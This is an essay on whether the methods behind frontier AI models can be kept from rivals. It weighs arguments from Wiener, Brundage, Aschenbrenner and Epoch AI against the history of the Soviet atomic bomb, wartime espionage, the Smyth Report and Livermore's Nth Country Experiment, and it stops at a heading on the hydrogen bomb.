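# Can the knowledge behind frontier AI models be kept secret?

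## The two positions and what there is to keep secret

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies sell access to their models, but in recent years they have told the public less and less about how they build them. Investors and governments are concerned with whether this secrecy can hold rivals back, and for how long. This is especially true of the governments of the United States and China, where officials regard AI as a source of military and economic power.

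Both sides of the argument cite the atomic bomb. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, many scientists said the weapon's main secret was out, because the world had learned that it worked. Some writers on AI think the release of a stronger language model has the same effect. Others reply that an announcement reveals little, because a rival still needs chips, skilled people and a lot of money, and because some of the methods are secret.

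### The argument from the bomb

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the possibility of the atomic bomb was the one secret about it that America might have kept. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he compares scientists to codebreakers. A codebreaker most needs to know that a message means something at all, which is why senders sometimes mix in nonsense to waste the other side's time. A scientist can likewise spend years on a problem that has no solution. The news that atomic explosives exist removes that risk, and someone who knows that the problem has an answer is already, in the wording of the revised edition, "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener thought others would need "merely a few years" for the rest. Hiroshima gave away what is usually called proof of possibility, which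 is the knowledge that something can be built, but not how to build it.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. A yes-or-no fact carries at most one bit of information, and the design of a bomb fills many volumes. What the fact changes is the decision to try. Suppose that a project costs *C* and would be worth *V*. A rival puts the chance that the thing can work at all at *p*, and its own chance of success, if the thing can work, at *q*. The project is worth starting when

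*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

A demonstration by someone else raises *p* to 1. This increases the expected return tenfold for a rival who had put *p* at 0.1, but barely changes it for one who had put it at 0.9. The demonstration doesn't change *C*, and it improves *q* only to the extent that it shows where to look, so a country without uranium gains little from another country's nuclear demonstration.

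Wiener's own text contains this condition, though people who repeat his argument tend to drop it. He expected other countries to need only a few years because able scientists and "existing laboratory facilities" were so widely distributed, so his estimate depended on resources. He mocked the American belief in a national "know-how", but granted that the United States had the most developed technique for combining many scientists and large sums of money in a single project.

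The atomic scientists' slogan that there was "no secret to be kept" rests on different grounds. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, recounts that the Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists believed Soviet physicists could discover the truths of nature as well as American ones could. They thought secrecy would slow the Soviets only slightly and would harm American science. This argument applies even if nobody ever uses a bomb. A committee of project scientists had made the point eight weeks before Hiroshima. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (Manhattan Project Metallurgical Laboratory, 1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the American monopoly would last a few years at most because scientists abroad knew the underlying facts. Others in the project reasoned more as Wiener did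 later. According to an account in the University of Chicago Magazine, one proposal was not to drop the bomb at all, in the hope of keeping the secret completely.

Politicians accepted the slogan with a qualification. President Truman, quoted in Time's *International Heads Up* in the autumn of 1945, said that the "essential theoretical knowledge" was already widely known. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that November that the practical production methods, which the Americans had developed at enormous expense and on a gigantic scale, still deserved protection. In *Loose Talk*, an essay on the history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) discusses these remarks alongside the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed to control uranium and let the knowledge spread, because facts travel more easily than thousands of tons of ore.

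### Making a large language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. To build one, engineers first collect data, mostly writing and computer code, then filter it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the next step, called pretraining, a neural network, which is essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions, predicts the next token in a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve the next prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar and many facts and gained some ability to reason. The numbers that make up the trained model are its weights. They fit in a file, and whoever has the file can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight.

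Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips, and people measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The newsletter Stratechery gives figures for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024: 671 billion weights, 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run alone, or some 57 days on 2,048 chips. Before such a run, researchers try out many designs on a smaller scale. These experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI.

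A pretrained network imitates writing and does not yet reliably answer questions. In post-training, engineers show it good answers, have people rate its replies, and reward it for solving problems that a computer can check, such as sums and programming exercises. With enough practice on these checkable problems, it becomes a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* contrasts V3, a conventional imitator of human writing, with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it.

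Post-training can also draw on somebody else's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI points out that the term strictly means training on the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each next token, which outside customers seldom see. The term is now also used for training on the finished text.

### The argument transferred to AI

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for six years, applied the argument to AI in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, published in early 2025, days after R1's release. He names two ingredients: scale, meaning millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. Since these suffice, he argues, America has "no secret ingredient" that it can protect forever. He had seen other companies match each OpenAI advance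 with a broadly similar and fairly simple recipe, typically within months and at most within a few years. They usually spent much less money, because they could use the tricks that researchers had published in the meantime. He compares R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit with a serious effort.

The same essay calls for tighter American export controls on AI chips. This is consistent with Brundage's view that methods spread, because Brundage thinks chips spread more slowly than methods, if they spread at all. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, also argued that DeepSeek's success did not invalidate the controls.

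The computer scientist Boaz Barak explicitly compared AI with the bomb in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory. In his view, the cost of a new technical advance falls exponentially with time, so the same feat goes from impossible to inevitable, and the first to manage it spends by far the most. He expects this of AI too. But he also notes that the comparison fails in one way, because physicists could work out with pen and paper roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and how large the explosion would be, while nobody can calculate what the next AI model will be able to do. If anything, that gap in theory makes a demonstration worth more in AI than it was in physics, because *p* starts lower. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in a headline in *Import AI 397* (2025), using a word from nuclear policy to write that DeepSeek "means AI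 proliferation is guaranteed".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) concedes that the basic idea behind language models was public, so companies with enough money could build good ones. But the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, and he expected their unpublished methods to become as useful as having ten to a hundred times more compute for whoever held them. He called these secrets "defensible" if security became much stricter. He argued that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, and that Wall Street trading firms already guard ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

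Aschenbrenner's example from the war is graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly it absorbs neutrons, found it suitable for a reactor, and reluctantly kept the result secret. A German physicist measured it wrongly and had no published figure to check against. According to Aschenbrenner, this led the German project to rely on heavy water instead, which doomed it. The error may not have been decisive, since the Germans were short of much else. Still, the example is awkward for Wiener, because the German physicists were already pursuing a chain reaction and lacked only the correct measurement for graphite.

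Epoch AI argues that compute, more than knowledge of methods, decides which companies lead. It accepts that a breakthrough encourages rivals, which it calls a "four minute mile" effect, and that ideas spread between companies through gossip, job changes and published hints, but it judges these effects too weak to close a tenfold gap in compute. A company that learned every method behind a new model on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. Companies with more chips also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could overturn its conclusion.

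### Secrets and scarce resources

Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "secret". People who doubt the argument from the bomb often say that the real secret of a leading laboratory is its chips, its staff or its capital. These are advantages, but they are secrets only if a complete and accurate description of them would let a competitor close the gap. A description of an unpublished training method might do that, but a description of a data center with a hundred thousand chips would not, because the competitor would still need the chips.

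By this test a developer has four things to hide: proof of possibility, algorithmic insights, tacit knowledge and weights. Proof of possibility is the hardest to keep secret for long, because the first public demonstration reveals it. Algorithmic insights are methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, and many could be explained in a short conversation. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Shapin connects it with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it, in which no amount of the first produces the second. Tacit knowledge passes the test least well, because even an honest description leaves part of it out, and it spreads mainly when the people who have it move. A thief who copies the weights has the finished product at once, but none of the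 understanding behind it, and can run it only with enough chips. *Situational Awareness* therefore treats the theft of weights and the theft of methods as separate dangers.

Compute, people and money are scarce, but they aren't secret. People are a partial exception, because a company that hires an experienced engineer gains tacit knowledge as well as labor.

Algorithmic insights and chips can stand in for each other, and this gives the dispute a common unit. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms:

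effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency.

A laboratory with ten times as many chips as its rival and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. If all its methods leak, it still has a tenfold advantage. *Situational Awareness* puts the usual rate of algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a laboratory needs two years of progress that nobody else shares to gain a tenfold advantage from its methods, and four years to gain a hundredfold one. If rivals catch up on methods in six months, the advantage is a factor of about 1.8. Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore depends on how long methods stay exclusive, unless single breakthroughs bring far larger gains than the trend, as he expects they will.

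### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument from the bomb contains three claims. The possibility claim is that knowing a thing to be possible conveys most of what a rival needs to know. The leakage claim is that the remaining knowledge soon gets out or others rediscover it. The bottleneck claim is that a lack of knowledge, not of resources, holds rivals back. Without the bottleneck claim, it doesn't follow that rivals will soon have the thing itself. Brundage accepts something close to the possibility and leakage claims but rejects the bottleneck claim. Aschenbrenner disputes that leakage is inevitable. His position also requires the bottleneck claim to be true, because otherwise guarding methods would gain little.

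The possibility claim would be stronger if rivals who had held back succeeded soon after an announcement without learning the method. It would be weaker if they were already convinced that success was possible, or if they stayed stuck for years until someone gave them details. Clean examples are rare because announcements usually include hints about the method, and a spy may have supplied more, so what each disclosure revealed matters as much as when it happened.

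The measure for the leakage claim is how long a particular method stays exclusive while capable rivals want it. Wiener gives a small example from his own war work. Three secret American projects needed the same integral equation, but the researchers on each could not learn of it from the others and had to arrive at it separately, losing six months to a year or more. A valuable method that competent outsiders still lacked after many years would be evidence against the claim. Such evidence is hard to find because a secret that holds leaves little trace in the public record, so the known cases lean towards leaks.

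The claim that knowledge is the bottleneck is best tested when a method becomes public. If companies with few chips then catch up, knowledge was holding them back, but if they understand the method and still have to wait for hardware, the constraint was resources. A rich competitor that trails despite having plenty of chips would also support the claim, though bad management can have the same effect.

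### Capability lag

The measure used here is capability lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching the same level. If the leader reaches it in January and the follower in August, the lag is seven months, regardless of how much the leader has improved since January.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader gains ten points a year on some test. A follower six months behind trails by five points. If both double their pace and the lag stays at six months, the follower trails by ten. The measured gap also depends on the test, because a developer can tune a model to well-known tests and leave it weaker elsewhere. Outsiders usually date the leader's achievement from its release. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished its first reasoning model, o1, some time before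 announcing it, so the true lag behind it was longer than the public dates suggest.

The length of a lag also does not show what caused it. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant time. Chinese companies have a similar record, which Epoch AI tentatively attributes to a gap in compute that has not changed much either. The lag would also stay constant if methods regularly took some months to leak. The two explanations can be distinguished when a leader publishes its method in full, because publication ends a shortage of knowledge within weeks but does not relieve a shortage of chips.

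## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. It had lost some 26 million people in the war, yet it repeated one of the largest industrial projects ever undertaken. Much of the belief that a technology spreads quickly once somebody has demonstrated it comes from this case, but Soviet scientists had more to go on than the news that the bomb worked. The Americans had published a long account of their project, Soviet spies had copied thousands of pages of its papers, and Soviet physicists had been working on the problem themselves since 1939.

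A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous factories. A nuclear reactor turns some ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can then extract. Both routes start with uranium ore. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, followed both.

### What each side knew before Hiroshima

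All the wartime projects grew out of the same published discoveries. The German chemist Otto Hahn found in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and he published almost immediately. In the spring of 1939 a French team published measurements that made a chain reaction look achievable, although the physicist Leo Szilard had begged them not to. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), nobody could contain the basic idea after that.

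Governments did not know whether a bomb would take kilograms of material or tons, or whether any country could afford the factories. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything, because a state that invested too little would lose its whole investment. He therefore counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets of the period.

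British physicists were the first to conclude in writing that an atomic bomb was possible. In July 1941 their committee, code-named MAUD, reported that one could be built within a few years. Britain shared the report with the United States, and a Soviet agent in London, John Cairncross, got a summary to Moscow that autumn. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian David Holloway says the Soviet Union did not act on it right away because the German army was driving towards Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

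Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Holloway estimates that it employed perhaps a thousand people by early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400. The Soviet leaders knew that the Americans were building a bomb, and one of their spies had given them a date for the planned test, but their own effort was still mostly laboratory work.

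### The German physicists at Farm Hall

The Germans had no such spies. When the news of Hiroshima broke, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Bomb Apologetics* that the prisoners believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Their reaction to the news is the best surviving record of how experts respond when they first get proof that something is possible.

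At dinner the German physicists refused to believe the news. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist of the German project, says he doesn't believe a word of it in the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images. Hahn says he had thought such a bomb impossible for another twenty years. The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock convinced them, and they at once began to guess how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck suggested enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, laboratory instruments that sort atoms by weight. Karl Wirtz favored diffusion. The Americans had used large plants of both kinds.

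Heisenberg's understanding changed within days. During the war he had at different times mentioned amounts of uranium-235 ranging from ten kilograms to several tons, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). That night he admitted to Hahn that he had never calculated the amount, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain the pure material. On 14 August he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with an essentially correct theory. The essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Bethe concluded that Heisenberg had lacked critical information during the war but "could have derived the information if he had tried".

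This is close to what Wiener described. A capable scientist had left a solvable problem alone because he thought it pointless, and the news sent him back to it. The inference fails if Heisenberg already knew the answer. The writer Thomas Powers argues that he did and hid it to deny Hitler a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence of any earlier calculation. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns that the British transcribed only what interested them and that most of what they transcribed survives only in English translation, so readers on every side find support in it. But the British were mainly interested in the technical talk, so the record is fairly good on who understood what.

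Besides confirming that the bomb worked, the broadcast and the next day's newspapers gave clues about how it was made. The prisoners discussed the size of the American workforce, up to 180,000 people, and inferred a method that would need that many workers.

Knowing the method would not have given Germany a bomb. In June 1942 its physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources at hand, and the army lost interest. Harteck said at Farm Hall that they could never have employed 56,000 workers, and Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000. Erich Bagge said that if the country had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. A demonstration in 1942 would have removed that last danger, but it would not have supplied the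 workers or protected the factories from Allied bombers, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker thought would certainly have destroyed them.

### What the explosion changed in Moscow

On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed an order that turned Kurchatov's project into a crash program, run by a special committee, with a new agency to build the plants. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a research paper from the US Air Force Academy, describes the result as a set of new, highly specialised industries under Stalin's constant supervision. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book of the same name, quotes him as saying "Ask for whatever you like."

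Part of the credit for this, but not all, surely belongs to the proof that a bomb was possible. A KGB officer later recalled that Beria had taken the spies' reports for disinformation, meant to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future". An explosion could settle that doubt in a way that no report could, because he distrusted the reports themselves.

But the war also ended in the same weeks, which freed people and materials. The United States had shown that it would use the weapon, and in Holloway's view the American monopoly alarmed Stalin more than the bomb itself. In the terms of the inequality given earlier, the explosion raised both the chance of success that Soviet leaders expected and the value they put on having a bomb, while peace reduced what they would have to give up to build one. All three changes made a Soviet effort more likely, so we cannot tell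 from the record how much each contributed.

In late 1942, well before Hiroshima publicly showed that a bomb could work, Kurchatov read the MAUD report and concluded that one was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Ord treats the Soviet expansion of 1942 as a response to evidence of feasibility, like the one after Hiroshima. But by his own figures, the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, so convincing the physicists had brought in only dozens of people. The project grew to hundreds of thousands only after the rulers were convinced too, and by then there were other reasons to go ahead.

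### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the Manhattan Project, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk. With an official account in print, he could prosecute anyone who went beyond it. According to Shapin, officials judged that everything in the report was already common knowledge, would soon come out, or was inessential to a country that wanted a bomb. The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out the key features of the weapon's design. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and a Russian translation appeared quickly.

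Ord thinks the report would have helped most countries greatly but gave the Soviet Union little, because spies had already delivered much of the same material. It mainly helped the Soviets confirm spies' reports that they did not entirely trust. One exception he gives is a sentence in the first printing about a difficulty in running reactors. The censors had meant to leave it out, and they deleted it from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

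His judgment holds for Kurchatov, who had seen the intelligence, but hardly anyone else had. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he presented what he had learned in seminars as his own suggestions. The thousands of engineers about to join the project could not see the secret papers either, but they could all read the American report, which was on public sale. Secrecy inside the Soviet project therefore made the report more valuable there. The historian Michael Gordin argues that it served the engineers as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve, and that Groves's critics were more right than wrong about the damage. This seems the better account for a program that had to grow several hundredfold in a few years.

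### Fuchs, Hall and the other spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in May 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager when he offered his help, worked there too. Both gave the Soviet Union descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and Ord dates Fuchs's most detailed set to October 1945. Having two independent sources mattered to the Soviets, who feared a deception. Fuchs apparently knew little about plutonium production, but other agents supplied information on that and on uranium separation. A Soviet participant later said the intelligence totaled about 10,000 typewritten pages.

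The spies also passed on facts much smaller than a design. In 1940 Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which put one out of reach. In 1943 they learned from the spies' reports that the British and Americans were working with natural uranium. They went back to the problem and found the right arrangement almost immediately. This episode is the clearest support for the possibility claim in the Soviet story, because the physicists learned that something could be done, without being told how, and soon worked it out. But it concerned only one component, and they were already experts in the field.

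Published research did not always help Soviet scientists right away. In 1940 an American journal published a paper on the element from which plutonium forms, but Soviet scientists did not see why it mattered until they learned more through espionage three years later.

Ord estimates from the whole record that key ideas leaked from the British and American projects within about two months to two years. He infers that an AI laboratory with security as strict as that of Los Alamos would lose its ideas about as fast, though he concedes that only the Soviets spied so well and that communist sympathies among Western scientists helped them. The lower figure fits the MAUD report, which took two months to reach Moscow. The upper figure looks too short. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should make a bomb, and the Soviets learned of it in March 1943, almost three years later.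 The delay is about two years only if it is counted from the first isolation of plutonium in early 1941. Leaks of this kind are certain over a decade, but a project that needs only three years can sometimes finish before they happen.

In *Restricted Data*, his history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein argues more broadly that knowledge is very hard to keep secret once it exists, and that nuclear knowledge is harder than most because it rests on physics that any trained person can learn. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, calls this one of the book's central contentions. The Soviet case is consistent with this, but spies carried much of what leaked early.

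### What the Soviet physicists knew already

Stolen papers are useful only to people who can understand them, and the Soviet Union had built up a strong school of physics in the 1920s and 1930s, centered on an institute in Leningrad. Two of its members, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, published papers on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. Before the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work, they had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, the same conclusion that had led Britain to start its project a year earlier. They used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who had wondered whether he should publish it.

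Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet scientists could have proceeded without the intelligence, though more slowly. They also repeated much of the work that the spies had reported, partly because most of them did not know about the reports. So the intelligence helped the project avoid dead ends, but it did not replace the scientists' own research.

The Soviets also had some German help. About 200 specialists went to the Soviet Union after the war, not all of them willingly. The most useful was Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project and then set up production near Moscow. His knowledge was tacit, and it came with him and his coworkers. Riehl was the only German to receive the title of Hero of Socialist Labor for the bomb. The National Security Archive (2019) has published American intelligence records that add to what is known about the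 Germans' role.

### The forecasts of a Soviet bomb

Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American officials, officers and scientists then became obsessed with how long other countries would take to build one. Histories of the period usually quote Groves as expecting the Soviet Union to need about twenty years. Many atomic scientists said about five, and the earlier estimate in the Franck Report was a few years at most. The forecasts differed mainly because the forecasters made different assumptions about what was scarce.

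| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 | Uranium was scarce and the West held nearly all of it |
| Atomic scientists | 1945 | About 1950 | Soviet physicists could discover the same facts |
| Weizsäcker and Wirtz at Farm Hall | August 1945 | 1955 or later | No reason on record |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Known Soviet industry, American experience |
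| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Late 1940s | By January 1951 | Limited uranium |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Uranium reserves as prewar surveys showed them |

Groves had grounds for his view. The United States and Britain had set out to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that America controlled 90 per cent of it. But his prediction for the first Soviet bomb was about sixteen years too late, compared with about one year for the scientists' prediction.

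They were accurate partly by luck, however, because they had not allowed for Fuchs and Hall. If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, it would have needed six or seven years, which is still much closer to five years than to twenty.

The prisoners at Farm Hall had the same argument on the first night. Heisenberg, considering the physics, thought the Russians could build a bomb too, because they had good people such as Lev Landau and only the method of separating uranium was hard. Hahn replied that the Americans and British were vastly superior in this respect, because he was thinking of the industry it required.

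The CIA's forecasts got worse with time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the first forecast gave a range of dates that missed the first Soviet test by only a few months. Further analysis moved the most likely date to mid-1953, and the agency repeated that estimate five days before the test. Steury blames a failure to combine the available information, including Soviet espionage, the Soviets' use of German scientists and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could be made to work.

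In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in eastern Germany told the analysts that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in refining uranium. American factories made three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied up to 60 tons of refined uranium a month, far more than the Soviets could get from their known reserves. The analysts trusted the reserve figures and decided that the Soviet program must be going badly.

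### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from some months to about three years. Ord reports one to two years as the usual figure. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two years, chiefly because the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route from spies in March 1943 rather than from the Smyth Report in August 1945. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years.

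Rhodes and Holloway are partly answering different questions. Rhodes compares the spies with the next available source of the same information. Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have learned from the explosion and the Smyth Report, so by his estimate it would have lost only its head start. Holloway asks when Soviet physicists would have finished their bomb without intelligence about the American one. They would then have lacked the American design too, and would have had more to invent and more chances to make mistakes.

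An early start on paper is also worth less than it seems. Between March 1943 and August 1945 Kurchatov had a small staff, and in 1943 he had only a couple of tons of uranium. A graphite reactor needed about fifty, so he could do little more than plan. If the bomb had to wait for plutonium, getting the stolen design two years early saved no time unless the Soviets would otherwise have finished their own design after the plutonium was ready. The more firmly a historian believes that the supply of material set the pace, the lower their estimate of the time saved by spying should be. The spies surely did spare the Soviets wasted effort. Kurchatov wrote that their reports let him skip many laborious stages of the work. He could also now treat the uranium route as the second choice, and that route had cost the Americans three times as much as the plutonium one and yielded fewer bombs.

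### Uranium and factories

The rival explanation is that the speed of the Soviet project was limited by how fast the country could find uranium and build factories. American spending makes this plausible. By Ord's figures, only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to scientific work, while 80 per cent went to the two large production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford.

In August 1945, the Soviet Union knew that an atomic bomb was possible and had most of the information it needed or would soon get it, but did not know where its uranium would come from. According to the New York Review of Books, uranium was also short during the war, when a graphite reactor like Enrico Fermi's in Chicago would have needed far more than Soviet physicists could get. Khariton went to Germany in May 1945 and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this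 saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Prospectors did not find the large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, until 1946.

That reactor started up in December 1946, and the bomb test followed thirty-two months later. The Americans had taken thirty-one months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The Soviets took about as long even though they already had a description of the bomb, which the Americans had to invent in that time. The simplest explanation is that the time needed to build production plants and make plutonium in them determined both schedules.

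The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, and stolen knowledge may have made up for slower construction. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, Kurchatov's team had planned to finish in two and a half years, but trouble with the reactor that made the plutonium delayed them by another eighteen months. If that is right, a skilled team with stolen knowledge still lost a year and a half getting the reactor to work.

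In June 1947 the CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small reactor, added the time the Americans had needed to get from that stage to a bomb, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. If they had known that the reactor was already running in December 1946, the same calculation would have given the summer of 1949. Their method was sound, but the forecast was wrong because they believed the Soviets had too little uranium for the program to go at full speed.

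Groves made the same mistake on a larger scale. He was right that uranium held the Soviet Union back, but wrong to treat the supply as fixed. Soviet mines had to work ore with as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the Americans had ore with 50 per cent or more, but poor ore is common and a determined state can mine more of it. According to official figures, over 600,000 people worked in the Soviet program in 1951, compared with 125,000 in the American program at its wartime peak. About half of the Soviet workers were mining or looking for uranium.

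## Bomb design after the secret was out: the Nth Country Experiment, the hydrogen bomb and lost know-how

The Soviet Union built its bomb with the help of stolen papers, so its success doesn't show how far a country could get with public information alone. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, set up an experiment to find out. It asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb without showing them anything secret.

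### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth country with an atomic bomb in 1960. American analysts had been asking which country would be fourth, and now began to write about the "Nth country", meaning any that might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore named the Nth Country Experiment after this worry.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving documents, which the Department of Energy censored heavily. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started work in spring 1964, soon after finishing their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the job to take one year, but Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The experiment ended with a "hypothetical test"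 in April 1967.

The bomb had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, so that having a few would give a small country more influence in foreign affairs. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computer support. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that the physicists might learn from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They all needed security clearances, since American law made any weapon design they produced secret from the start.

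The physicists said they could have designed a Hiroshima-type bomb much sooner. They chose the Nagasaki type because it left more room for later improvement and they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results. A country in a hurry would therefore probably have needed less than three years to produce a first design on paper.

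Dobson and Selden didn't learn whether their design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the senior weapons designer who edited the report, took them aside. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Not everyone accepts this as proof. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the censors removed every passage that could settle the matter. In the remaining text, the reviewers report that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures and that the physicists were too confident in the force they expected. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. The Nuclear Museum also treats the result as undetermined.

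The documents published in 2025 count somewhat against Wellerstein, who wrote that the main report never implies that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work. When Frank introduced the later briefings to government officials, he called the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the result as a workable design. But Frank worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and outsiders still cannot check its calculations. Livermore's experts probably expected a real explosion, though they have never said publicly how large.

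Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The two or three physicists who produced the experiment's design never had to make plutonium, which was the main expense of the imaginary country's program. An appendix to the report estimated that the necessary reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people.

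The experiment also can't show how much the physicists gained just from knowing that a bomb was possible, because no second group worked without that knowledge. They listed it ("knowing that a bomb could be built") as one of two advantages over the wartime scientists. The other was the large literature published since 1945, and no second group worked without that either. The three were also not a representative sample of the world's physicists. When asked whether any three would have done as well, Frank suggested not, because these had been in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates in physics. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and the censors removed a section of their report on possible security leaks they noticed there.

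Kennedy's forecast depended on more than how hard a bomb was to design. By the mid-1990s, half a century after Hiroshima, only six countries had set off a nuclear explosion, and three more had, or had once had, the means to do so. Many governments had decided they did not want the bomb, and others could not get the material for one. If three recent graduates could produce a credible design from library books, a lack of design knowledge is probably not why the number stayed so low.

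### The hydrogen bomb

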